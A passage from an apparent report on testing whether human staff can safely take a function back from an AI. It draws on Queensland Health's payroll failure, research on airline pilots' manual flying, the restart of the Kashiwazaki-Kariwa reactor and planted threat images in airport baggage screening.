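An organisation could be in the same position when a supplier withdraws an AI on a fixed date. If staff fail their test a week before that date, managers can't leave the function with the AI for another six months, so they will be tempted to decide that the failure was not serious. They would do better to negotiate an extension before the trial begins, while they can still honestly say they do not know whether they will need it.

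The option of going back is also temporary. ERAM replaced both the old main system and its backup, so the FAA could not keep them in reserve indefinitely. A team that takes over from an AI will also lose its fallback at some point.

### The cost of doing the work twice

Queensland Health's board had a practical reason for refusing a full comparison. Payroll staff had less than 48 hours between the end of a pay run and pay day, and they used part of that time for urgent corrections. About 650 of them looked after 78,000 employees, an average of roughly 120 each. A full parallel run could have required them to enter much of the same information twice, once in a program they did not know well, and someone would then have had to investigate the differences.

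Margaret Berenyi, the head of CorpTech, told the inquiry that delay, too, might have cost the state about A$1 million a month. At that rate, three more months of repeated comparisons would have cost about A$3 million, plus the extra staff. That is small compared with the fortnightly payroll of A$210 million, though it is a large sum relative to the original IBM contract.

Paying for extra staff does not completely solve the problem, because it changes what the trial measures. If the organisation hires temporary workers, the team may pass with 30 people and then have to manage with 20. If experienced staff do both jobs instead, they get tired and make mistakes they would not make in normal work, so a ready team may fail. The trial should include a period with only the staff and hours the organisation intends to pay for afterwards.

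When an AI returns a function to humans, it can in many cases run its half of the comparison without extra human labour. The extra work falls on people who already have other duties, such as the pharmacists who now manage the stock. Someone else has to take over those duties during the trial, or the pharmacists will have only their leftover time to check prescriptions.

Tiredness can also affect the people who judge the results. A risk assessment written two weeks before Queensland Health's launch described the project staff as fatigued and the organisation as suffering from "project exhaustion". The exhaustion came more from years of delays and long working days than from entering pay twice. The assessment treated it as a reason not to delay further, although the tired staff were about to face the most difficult weeks of the change. Managers can reduce this pressure by setting a trial's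 maximum length in advance, and by letting people who have not worked on the trial decide whether the team has passed.

### Testing programs and testing people

Both migrations were tests of software more than of people, and in Queensland the staff's side of the change went badly too. Nobody had tested the whole process under launch-like conditions with the staff who prepared the data. For the first pay run, those staff had one week instead of the usual two to enter information, using unfamiliar screens and forms that differed between districts.

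The managers had also moved roster processing from individual hospitals to regional centres, so payroll officers who had known employees and their working patterns now dealt with strangers. When managers told all staff to contact payroll directly with questions, the calls took the officers away from work that would have prevented more calls. Temporary workers who did not know Queensland Health or its payroll then answered the telephones.

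IBM argued to the inquiry that such problems outside its software had caused the failure to pay people accurately. Chesterman accepted that they had contributed but found that faults in the software had also contributed materially. Comparing what two programs calculate from the same finished rosters would have revealed some of the software faults, but not whether an officer could read a faxed roster and enter it before Sunday night.

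A successful comparison is also weaker evidence that people are reliable than that software is. If a payroll program calculates a Sunday rate correctly once, it will do so for everyone in the same situation until the program or its data changes. A programmer can correct a mistake for all 78,000 employees at once. A payroll officer may calculate the rate correctly on Monday and get it wrong on Friday after nine hours of work, and teaching one officer does not prevent the others from making the same mistake. People who take over a function from an AI therefore need to repeat the comparison across different shifts, workloads and team members.

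## Airline pilots tested with the automation off

Airlines regularly test their pilots, whose daily work is to supervise a machine. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems for 90 per cent of their flying time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The officials said that no industry-wide analysis confirms the figure. Pilots must still be able to fly the aircraft when the automation fails or misleads them. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they can expect the automation to work again afterwards.

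"Manual flying" can mean several things, because pilots can switch off each part of the automation separately. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and the flight management computer follows the planned route. The flight director displays which way to steer, so a pilot who follows it while steering by hand still has a good deal of help.

### Simulator checks, recent landings and supervised flights

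In a simulator check, pilots fly a replica of their cockpit while an examiner introduces failures and grades their response. At the British airline described in Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), the annual licence check took two days and included a four-hour simulator session. These checks do not necessarily test hand flying. US rules allow varying levels of automation, and one pilot who conducts checks for the FAA told the Office of Inspector General that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because a mistake would count against them.

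US airline pilots must also have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, as Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. US reactor operators, by comparison, have to work whole shifts to stay qualified. The pilots' rule is easy to enforce, but it counts takeoffs and landings without measuring skill. A pilot who flies by hand for five minutes on each of three flights gets 15 minutes of manual practice in three months.

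Pilots new to an aircraft type begin supervised line flying after passing their simulator checks. They fly scheduled passenger services beside an instructor who can take the controls at any moment. The airline has to correct the results for the instructor's help before treating them as unassisted performance, as in the pharmacy trial where the AI can block a prescription.

### Steady hands, lost place

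In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the physical and mental parts of flying separately. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. On average, they had flown almost 18,000 hours in their careers and 623 in the past year. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions as a colleague normally would.

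To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director, and by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying by hand from the basic instruments at least sometimes. During the arrival, the pilots strayed by more than ten knots from four of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 with the flight director and seven with neither. The differences were not statistically significant, and the pilots almost never left their course.

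The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and only two in the other. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which condition had the 12 misses. Casner and colleagues describe hand control as somewhat rusty but mostly intact. That seems fair for holding a course but rather generous for controlling speed in a missed approach.

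Next the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer. They had all learned this in basic training but had not practised it recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble later in the flight, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished without any such error.

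The researchers then used fault injection. They secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, and introduced three faults.

| Fault (16 pilots) | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Left assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 15 | 15 | 15 |

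How many pilots passed the airspeed test would have depended on the readiness criterion. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, so all would have passed if they only had to notice the fault, but just one avoided the stall warning, which activates when the wings are about to lose lift. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power.

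Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. A comparison this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result fits the researchers' suspicion that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. With a sample of 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that these pilots had lost practice because they had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating. These pilots may also have been less attentive in general.

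Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much skill each had lost. But its results match the pattern in an older experiment from 1971, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had declined significantly.

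When an organisation takes a function back from an AI, its staff may look competent because they still handle the tools fluently. A pharmacist may find the right dose in seconds but forget to ask for a kidney test that the AI used to request. A trial therefore has to let staff decide for themselves what to do next, without giving them a checklist written for the trial.

### Recent practice and total experience

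Ebbatson's thesis shows how much pilots who pass the same check can differ in manual flying. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in the simulator immediately after their annual check, which none had failed. Each flew an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Low cloud then forced a missed approach. An examiner rated 78 per cent of the pilots "desirable" and 22 per cent "tolerable", meaning that they were not necessarily endangering the aircraft but should not be an example to others. The thesis's main experiment also led to a 2010 journal paper with Harris, Huddlestone and Sears.

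These weaker pilots had met the minimum that the check required, so they were not false passes. But an airline that recorded only "pass" could not have told them apart from the best pilots in the group. The ratings seem fairly reliable, since a second examiner independently watched 16 of the flights and put the pilot in the same group in 15 of them.

The number of approaches that pilots had flown by hand in the past month correlated with their performance, most strongly with how steadily they held their airspeed. After allowing for total career hours, Ebbatson found that this recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that steadiness. Career hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. He compared recent practice with dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance.

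A safe landing can depend on speed control. In one accident Ebbatson describes, the crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly by hand into England's East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They had not set up the flight director correctly, so it did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed, they turned it off and continued on basic instruments. The aircraft was only slightly too high and should have been able to recover, but the handling pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. The investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate.

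Ebbatson also measured how hard the pilots worked to stay on their path. He separated the recorded movements of each control into slow and fast components and calculated the strength of each. A large airliner responds slowly, so two pilots can follow nearly the same path while one makes small, early corrections and the other keeps overcorrecting. Bainbridge had described the same difference between experienced and inexperienced plant operators. Assessors who compared only outputs, as in the Queensland payslip comparison, would judge the two pilots equally ready, although the one who overcorrects has less attention to spare if something else goes wrong.

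Ebbatson combined two measures of the flight path with two of the control movements in a model that matched the examiner's verdict for about 90 per cent of pilots, but a rule that called every pilot desirable would have been right for 78 per cent. The model failed to identify a quarter of the weaker pilots, and he tested it on the same pilots he had used to build it.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. Random selection makes it less likely that the results reflect who chose to volunteer. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than did total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

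These findings make recent practice a better guide than seniority for choosing who works an organisation's first shifts without an AI. It is less certain that more practice would turn weak performers into strong ones. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may do it more often because they are good at it, and Ebbatson suggests that attitude influences how often pilots switch the automation off. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later performance. Randomly assigning extra practice to some pilots would help measure that effect.

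### Practice that nobody counted

In 2016 the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited analysed their own data on autopilot use. The FAA had urged airlines in January 2013 to promote manual flying, but three years later it had not established whether pilots were doing more of it.

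Two of the nine airlines discouraged flying by hand under normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy gave pilots almost no chance to practice.

The auditors also could not rely on pilots to judge their own skill. They cite Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), a study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and examiners scored them on a five-point scale on which 4 met the FAA's standard. Average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs. Airlines employed these pilots at the time, so either their skills had declined since their last check or the check had not included flying these manoeuvres without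 automation.

In 2013 the FAA issued a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to train and evaluate pilots on manually flown arrivals and departures. The rule also requires training in recovering from a stall and in flying without reliable airspeed readings, a failure that almost all of Casner's pilots had trouble handling. The auditors asked how the FAA knew that the additional manoeuvres would be enough to maintain skill, and considered the question unresolved because the agency had not explained how it knew.

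The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It is not legally binding, and the FAA lists it as active. The rule requiring pilots to make three takeoffs and landings within 90 days was still in force in 2026. An airline can satisfy that rule by counting landings, but it needs its flight recordings to measure how long its pilots flew by hand. An organisation that expects to take work back from an AI would be wise to start keeping a similar record of manual work years in advance.

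### What a pass says about ordinary flights

Casner, Ebbatson, and Haslbeck and Hoermann all tested pilots in simulators, and none reports following the same pilots back to passenger flights. Their results are therefore an indirect guide to who will fly well with passengers. Ebbatson expected pilots to perform better in the simulator than in real flight, especially in abnormal circumstances. His pilots had also just spent two days on their annual check, and he suggests that future studies test people shortly before the check. An organisation that tests its staff on the last day of a refresher course will likewise see them at their best.

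Accidents are too rare to show whether pilots who are weak at manual flying have more of them. Suppose poor manual flying causes one airline accident a year, 22 per cent of pilots are weak at it, and weak pilots are twice as likely as others to have such an accident. Weak pilots would then account for about 36 per cent of these accidents, or three or four out of ten over a decade. If skill made no difference, they would account for about two. Ten accidents are too few to tell with confidence whether the difference is due to skill or chance.

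Accident records also leave out crews who make the same mistakes and land safely. According to the auditors, a US government study published in 1994 found errors in monitoring the aircraft in 31 of 37 airline accidents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often crews make such errors on uneventful flights.

Line observation can help supply that figure. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on normal flights and records their errors and how they deal with them. The FAA lists these audits among the sources airlines should use to decide which abnormal situations their pilots must be able to handle. The audits keep no record of who made each error, to encourage crews to behave normally. An airline can use them to learn which errors its crews make most often, but it can't compare a pilot's errors with that pilot's last simulator grade.

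Airlines could use flight recordings to check whether pilots' test results match their everyday flying, because the recordings show how steadily a pilot held speed on hundreds of real approaches. Ebbatson thought his measures might be suitable for this but had not tried them on data from real aircraft. An airline would need its pilots' consent to connect the recordings with their check results, and pilots who fear punishment may refuse. A hospital or benefits office could make a similar comparison more easily if it agreed the terms with its staff before the trial. It could then compare each person's test results with the errors that auditors find in their work over the following year.

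### An instructor in the other seat

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the ground short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The captain at the controls was an experienced pilot but new to the 777. He had passed the simulator stage of his training and was on a line flight with an instructor in the other seat. According to the Office of Inspector General, US investigators concluded that the crew had not properly understood the automation, had let the speed drop because of poor monitoring and had failed to abandon the landing correctly.

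In this accident, two safeguards failed on the same approach. The simulator checks had not revealed that the pilot might lose track of his speed, and the instructor did not correct the error in time. One accident isn't enough to show that simulator checks are poor predictors, since thousands of pilots pass them and never crash.

An instructor has to let trainees make mistakes to see whether they correct them. If he takes over at the first deviation, the airline learns little about what the trainee would have done next, but the longer he waits, the less time he has to rescue the flight. Trainees may also be relying on him to speak up, while he takes their silence as a sign that they have noticed the mistake.

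Airlines can reduce this danger by fixing the point of intervention in advance. They can, for example, require the instructor to call for a missed approach whenever the speed falls five knots below the target at low altitude. A hospital could likewise tell its AI to block any prescription above a stated dose without waiting to see whether the pharmacist reconsiders. Such a rule also makes trials comparable. If one instructor intervenes at five knots and another at 15, the number of interventions will depend as much on the instructors as on the trainees.

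### Rehearsed failures and dangerous ones

A different weakness of the simulator checks that precede supervised flying is that pilots often know what is coming. If an examiner always simulates an engine failure at the same point in the takeoff, candidates can prepare for it. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA experiment, also led by Casner, that presented pilots with abnormal events both in the predictable way usual in airline training and in a way closer to the surprises of a real flight. The results suggested that responses practised in training may not carry over well to real flights.

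A scripted check gives every candidate the same failure, so examiners can compare them fairly and a pilot who loses a job over a failed check can't blame bad luck. Engine failures also belong in every check because they are dangerous. A sensible compromise is to keep the standard manoeuvres and add a fault that the examiner draws from a large pool. Candidates would then know the kind of skill they must show but not the problem they will face.

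Defenders of simulators also point out that some failures can be tested only in a simulator. No airline would falsify every airspeed reading on a passenger flight to see whether the crew would stall the plane. Casner and colleagues did so safely 16 times in the simulator, and found a weakness that years of uneventful flying might never have revealed. The simulator is not to blame when a predictable script hides a weakness.

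In supervised line flying, a trainee deals with real weather, delays and tired colleagues for weeks but may not meet a single serious failure. Airlines therefore need the simulator test as well, and a good result in one can't make up for a poor result in the other. A benefits office could create a test similar to the simulator by running old claims through a copy of its system and planting errors in them, including some that would be too harmful to try on people waiting for money.

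## Reactor operators and the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

US nuclear plants, like airlines, rely on both recent practice and simulator tests, but they require far more practice. The nuclear industry also has a rare example of people resuming a function after many years away. In January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) restarted unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant on the Sea of Japan, after almost 14 years. No AI had done the operators' work in the meantime, because the reactor was shut down. But the operators were out of practice, and many had never done the work at all.

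### Shifts, supervised hours and a yearly test

The federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* require an operator at a US power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That comes to 56 or 60 hours of doing the job, whereas an airline pilot needs only three takeoffs and landings in 90 days.

An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague, in the position he or she will fill, before returning. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. This makes sense because an operator can remember how a pump works without knowing that it is currently out of service.

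An operator who missed eight quarters needs the same 40 hours as one who missed a single quarter, provided that both have kept their other qualifications current. A licence covers only one plant, expires after six years unless renewed, and ends when the operator leaves the company. The 40 hours alone could not return an operator with an expired licence to duty.

Every operator also follows a requalification programme, which restarts at least every two years and includes a written exam and an annual operating test. In the standard version, operators must practise startups, shutdowns, and responses to losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater every year. Every two years they must also practise responding to rarer faults, including the failure of an automatic system that helps control the chain reaction. They can use a simulator for anything they do not do in the plant. A plant may replace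 this list of exercises with a programme based on an analysis of the job, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves.

Gan and Gan argue that rules like these should ensure a stated level of unaided ability until help arrives. In their example, a team loses 10 per cent of its ability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the minimum until then, the team has to start about 37 per cent above it. If a hospital sets its pass threshold at the lowest safe level, a team that barely passes will become unsafe as soon as its skills begin to fade.

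### Building a test out of faults

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* explains how to design the roughly hour-long simulator part of a test. The examiner starts the simulated plant in a plausible state, such as running at reduced power with one pump under repair, and changes that starting state often so that operators can't guess what will happen. Smaller faults usually come first, followed by a serious one that shuts the reactor down.

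At least one more piece of equipment must fail after the crew has begun its emergency procedures, and the failure should affect the crew's decisions. For example, losing a pump that forces cooling water into the reactor at high pressure hardly changes the crew's plan after a large pipe break, but it matters a great deal after a small break if no other such pump is available.

Examiners can also make a problem worsen gradually. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through tubes and boils a separate supply of water. An examiner can start a slight leak in one tube and watch whether the crew allows for it in later decisions. The tube then bursts in some tests but not in others, so that crews can't assume a leak will lead to a rupture. The NRC also advises examiners to trigger faults when the plant reaches a certain state or the crew takes a certain action, rather than only at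 set times, so that a slow crew doesn't face its third problem while still working on the first.

Much of the verdict depends on critical tasks, the actions operators must get right to keep the plant and the public safe. For each one, the crew must receive a signal to act, be able to see whether the action worked, and have a realistic chance of succeeding. The task also needs a measurable limit. The NRC's example of a bad limit is an instruction to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, because an operator who waits until the pressure reaches zero has still complied. The pharmacy's criterion avoids this mistake by requiring pharmacists to catch planted overdoses before release.

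Examiners can add critical tasks after the test, since they can't foresee everything a crew will do. If operators create a new danger, it counts against them even if they later deal with it. But starting a safety system by hand is a critical task only when the automatic system should have started it and did not. The test measures how well crews work with a plant's automatic protection, which they will also have on their next real shift. A hospital that permanently takes a function back from an AI loses the AI's protection, so its test would need to include the errors that the AI used to catch easily as well as those it might have missed.

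### Grading the crew and its members

When the NRC itself runs a requalification test, the plant proposes which crews will take it, and the NRC has to agree. This makes it harder for a plant to send only its best people. NRC examiners and the plant's own evaluators then grade each crew separately.

An operator who made a serious mistake also has to answer questions about it, which helps the examiners distinguish a slip from a gap in knowledge. The operator fails if they get the lowest score on two factors in the same area of competence, or on one if the mistake endangered the plant or the public. Examiners must not give the lowest score based on simulator performance alone.

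If a crew fails, all its members are expected to retrain and pass another evaluation before they return to licensed work. This includes those who made no mistake themselves, since a crew can fail because nobody challenged a wrong diagnosis. A pharmacy could also grade both individuals and the team to find out whether it has one weak pharmacist or a team whose members don't check each other's work.

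Plants normally run and grade the annual test themselves. For new operators, the NRC let plants write the exams but kept running and grading the simulator test itself (NRC, 1998). Licensed operators also used to have to pass an NRC-run test during each six-year licence term (Federal Register, 1994). NRC staff supported dropping this requirement, reporting that trial inspections of the plants' own programmes had found several problems that the NRC's exams would have missed. A regional examiner still follows up after each round of tests, according to an NRC inspection procedure. That check is useful because a plant that fails its own operators has to find others to cover their shifts.

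### Who declares a facility ready

Operators can pass their tests while the rest of the facility is unprepared, so the US Department of Energy, which owns nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, requires a wider review before a hazardous nuclear facility starts up or restarts. The department's *Verification of Readiness to Start Up or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2010), known as Order 425.1D, set the rules until *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) replaced it. The current version is *DOE O 425.1F* (August 2026).

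Usually, the contractor that runs the facility prepares it and declares it ready. Reviewers independent of that preparation then check the claim, and a designated official authorises the start. For the smaller reviews, called readiness assessments, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Procedure 7. Evaluating and Conducting Readiness Assessments (RAs)* describes a typical sequence: the contractor leads one review, then the department leads another. Under the 2026 order, the head of the department's local office must make sure the reviews cover the right matters. Nobody may start the facility until the reviews are complete and the required officials have approved.

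An earlier version of the U.S. Department of Energy order stresses that the reviews are not "tools of line management to achieve readiness". If managers could call in the reviewers to find out what was still missing, they would have a reason to declare readiness too early. The reviewers would also be judging preparations they had helped make. But an outside team may discover a problem only at the end, when it is expensive to fix.

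At Queensland Health, the same board loosened the criteria and let the launch proceed. In the hypothetical hospital, the chief pharmacist could declare the team ready, pharmacists from another hospital could check that judgment, and the medical director could authorise the handover. The director would then have two opinions, one from people who did not have to defend their own work.

### Almost 14 years without a running reactor

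All seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had gone offline by March 2012, a year after three reactors melted down at Tepco's Fukushima Daiichi plant. According to Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* (2026), unit 6 passed the regulator's safety screening in 2017. Flaws in Tepco's measures against terrorism then led to a ban on operating it, and the company did not finish gaining local consent until December 2025. Tepco's operators therefore could not practice on the reactor for more than eight years after the screening.

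Tepco told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that, by the time of the restart, about 60 per cent of the people scheduled to operate units 6 and 7 had no experience. The figure covers both units, so the share at unit 6 alone may have been different. Tepco had not run a reactor since March 2012, so the other 40 per cent were out of practice unless they had worked elsewhere. The company had the same two problems as the Finnish accounting firm, where Sue had lost a skill and Amy had never fully learned it.

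Tepco gave the operators exercises on a simulator at the site and sent them to train at other nuclear plants. In a simulator, a crew can practise the same startup ten times, or run a simulated accident until they understand what went wrong. At a plant with a running reactor, operators can see how a shift handles minor defects, maintenance teams and paperwork.

Few plants in Japan were suitable. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 is a boiling water reactor, and before 2026 only two reactors of that general type had restarted, both in 2024. The others in operation were pressurised water reactors, which have steam generators and require different procedures. Under US rules, shifts at another plant would not count towards an operator's minimum, since the licence covers only one plant.

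A hospital could also send its pharmacists for a few months to another hospital where people still check prescriptions by hand. If every hospital in a region adopts the same AI, the region will have no hospital left where staff can relearn the work.

### A start in stages, and three alarms

Tepco planned to increase the reactor's power gradually. Operators who start a plant this way use hold points, where they stop until someone has checked specified results. According to Nuclear News' *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026), Tepco had to inspect the equipment and the regulator had to confirm the results before Tepco could send steam through the plant. Tepco finished its inspection in October 2025. After startup, it planned to inspect two cooling systems and test the whole plant under load. It needed the regulator's final certificate before commercial operation.

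The first problem appeared in a test before the reactor started. Unit 6 has 205 control rods, which absorb neutrons to restrain the chain reaction. An alarm should have sounded when a second rod was withdrawn, but it did not. Tepco returned the withdrawn rod, then found and corrected a wrong setting. The alarm then worked, and the start moved from 20 to 21 January. Like fault injection, the test revealed a broken safeguard before anyone needed it.

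At 7.02 on the evening of 21 January, operators began to withdraw the rods. Another alarm sounded during the startup, and Tepco shut the reactor down the next day. Engineers suspected the system that operates the rods and replaced a component, but this did not solve the problem. They eventually found that the alarm had reacted to slight changes in the current in one cable, which Tepco said were within a safe range. The company changed the alarm setting and started the reactor again on 9 February. This time operators withdrew the rods in batches of 26, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

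Changing an alarm setting after the alarm has stopped a startup can be the right decision, because people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off at harmless values. But it also looks a little like Queensland Health's board regrading its defects, so the engineers should be able to justify the new setting from the behaviour of the equipment, and somebody with no stake in the schedule should agree. Tepco gave a technical reason, and it had accepted an 18-day delay while it looked for one.

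Unit 6 sent electricity to the Tokyo area on 16 February, for the first time in 14 years. In March an alarm indicated a minor electricity leak, and Tepco stopped generating for eight days. The company had planned to begin commercial operation on 26 February and then on 18 March, but began on 16 April, about 50 days after the first planned date. It intends to run the reactor until the next regular inspection in April 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

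### Equipment faults and untested crews

All three delays began with alarms or electrical equipment. Years of work on the idle plant, followed by formal inspections, had still left faults that appeared during startup. The stages were useful because they gave Tepco natural places to stop. If the company had promised Tokyo full power from the first day, it would have found it much harder to act on each alarm.

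There is less evidence about the people, but they stopped when something was wrong, even though stopping cost money. The plant's chief, Takeyuki Inagaki, said before the February start that he still believed it had been his responsibility to shut the reactor down for a deeper investigation. According to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, units 6 and 7 together would add an estimated ¥100 billion a year to Tepco's earnings. On that estimate, the 18 days cost Tepco roughly ¥2.5 billion.

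Inagaki's decision is good evidence that managers at the plant will accept a delay, but weak evidence of how a crew would handle a sudden accident. His staff had days to consult specialists about the cable, but they might have only minutes after a serious pipe break. A nationally watched restart also attracts unusual care, and a company has good reason to put its strongest operators on shift. The operators' performance in an uneventful week a year later would be more informative.

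The press reports describe problems with rods, cables and alarms, and attribute none of the delays to the control-room crews. They include no simulator scores or counts of operators' mistakes, so they cannot show whether the newcomers performed worse than the veterans. Tepco could compare how crews with different shares of newcomers carry out the same routine tasks during the first year. It would have to allow for the possibility that managers gave the newcomers easier shifts.

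A hospital might make a similar mistake if its first month without the AI went well. Even if few patients were harmed and managers acted sensibly whenever the computers failed, the hospital would not know whether a newly trained pharmacist can recognise a rare drug interaction without help.

The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in May 2022, and its owner later set out to restart it. The gap was shorter than at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, so the owner could look for people who had run the same control room only a few years earlier. Under US rules, operators lost their licences as soon as they left the company, so the formal requirement was demanding even for those who mainly needed a refresher. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the larger task was to train people who had never operated a reactor, and there were few recently active colleagues to teach them. An organisation that thinks it may one day take a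 function back from an AI has a similar reason to decide early, while the people who used to do the work are still available.

### From the simulator to the control room

The test's predictive validity is hard to measure directly because, as with airline pilots, serious accidents are too rare to reveal most false passes, and operators who fail have no chance to prove the test wrong.

The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), which examines how the current exam standards worked in their first two years, offers some indirect evidence. From 2021 to 2023, the NRC recorded 1,169 inspection findings at US reactors and linked 19 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, to training. The share could be this low because the tests kept unready people out of control rooms, or because the equipment was reliable enough to give operators few chances to fail, even if the tests were weak. The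 number also depends on what inspectors notice, and the NRC decided that its inspectors needed training to recognise gaps in operators' basic knowledge.

The review also describes a real startup on 21 December 2022, in which licensed operators withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on the startup rate, which measures how quickly the chain reaction grows. The plant's investigation found that they had not monitored enough different instruments and had not decided in advance which values were critical. Operators practise startups every year under the standard programme, so the event shows that licensed operators can fail at a familiar task, though a single event can't show how often this happens.

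The tests themselves have some weaknesses. The NRC audited 14 operating tests for new operators and found two cases in which a task met the definition of a critical task but nobody had marked it as one. One of these tasks was isolating a ruptured steam generator. No candidate had performed the tasks badly, so the omission did not affect the results. In an NRC-run requalification test, at least 80 per cent of the outline must reflect what operators covered in their latest round of training. This is a fair way to check whether they learned the material, but a good score may partly reflect how recently they practised.

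Researchers at Halden in Norway have used a control-room simulator for decades to study how licensed crews deal with accidents. In one large study, the same crews faced a burst steam generator tube twice. The first version gave them clear signs of the burst. In the second, a broken steam line hid the radiation readings that usually point to a burst tube, and the crews differed much more in how long they took. A test with only the clear version would have made the crews look more alike than they were. A hospital that tests its pharmacists by planting only textbook overdoses could likewise underestimate how much they differ.

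The main purpose of the Halden study was to test whether specialists could predict crews' errors by analysing a task in advance. The researchers checked these predictions against what the crews did in the simulator. They did not compare the simulator results with the same crews' later work in a real plant, so the study is better evidence of which faults separate strong crews from weak ones than of how either would perform in an accident.

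Operators in a simulator also know that something will go wrong within the hour. The NRC tells examiners to avoid long gaps between faults, because waiting for the next one puts people under undue stress. In the plant, a crew may go for months without a serious fault, and the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that people are bad at watching for such rare events. A simulator can show how well operators diagnose a fault they expect, but to find out whether they would notice one at the end of a quiet night, someone has to introduce it during their ordinary work, as airport security managers do.

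## Planted faults in airport security screening

Airport security managers use threat image projection to test baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals the test.

The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 text by the psychologist Broadbent on radar operators and industrial inspectors, who also watch for things that seldom appear. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports that the FAA announced the technique for US checkpoints that year and that officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. The planted images were therefore meant to improve the screeners' work as well as measure it, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

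### How the software picks and scores an image

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses four years of cabin-baggage results from a European airport, where 728 screeners inspected almost 1.2 million planted images. The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images. More than half of the images showed bombs, and each object appeared from four angles. The software chose each image and its position in the bag at random, and added images to 2.9 per cent of bags. Airports generally use between 1 and 4 per cent.

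Because the planted item's position is random, a pistol may lie in plain view on a jumper in one bag and behind a laptop in the next. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners considered about a third of these combined images unrealistic.

Scores also depend on who controls the settings. On one manufacturer's machines, a supervisor can change how often images appear, how long screeners have to decide and which image library the software uses, according to Rapiscan Systems' *Rapiscan Threat Image Projection*. A manager who wanted better scores could get them by choosing easier images. In the UK, the contractor QinetiQ creates the threat items and reviews the finished libraries on behalf of the authorities, which makes it harder to raise scores this way.

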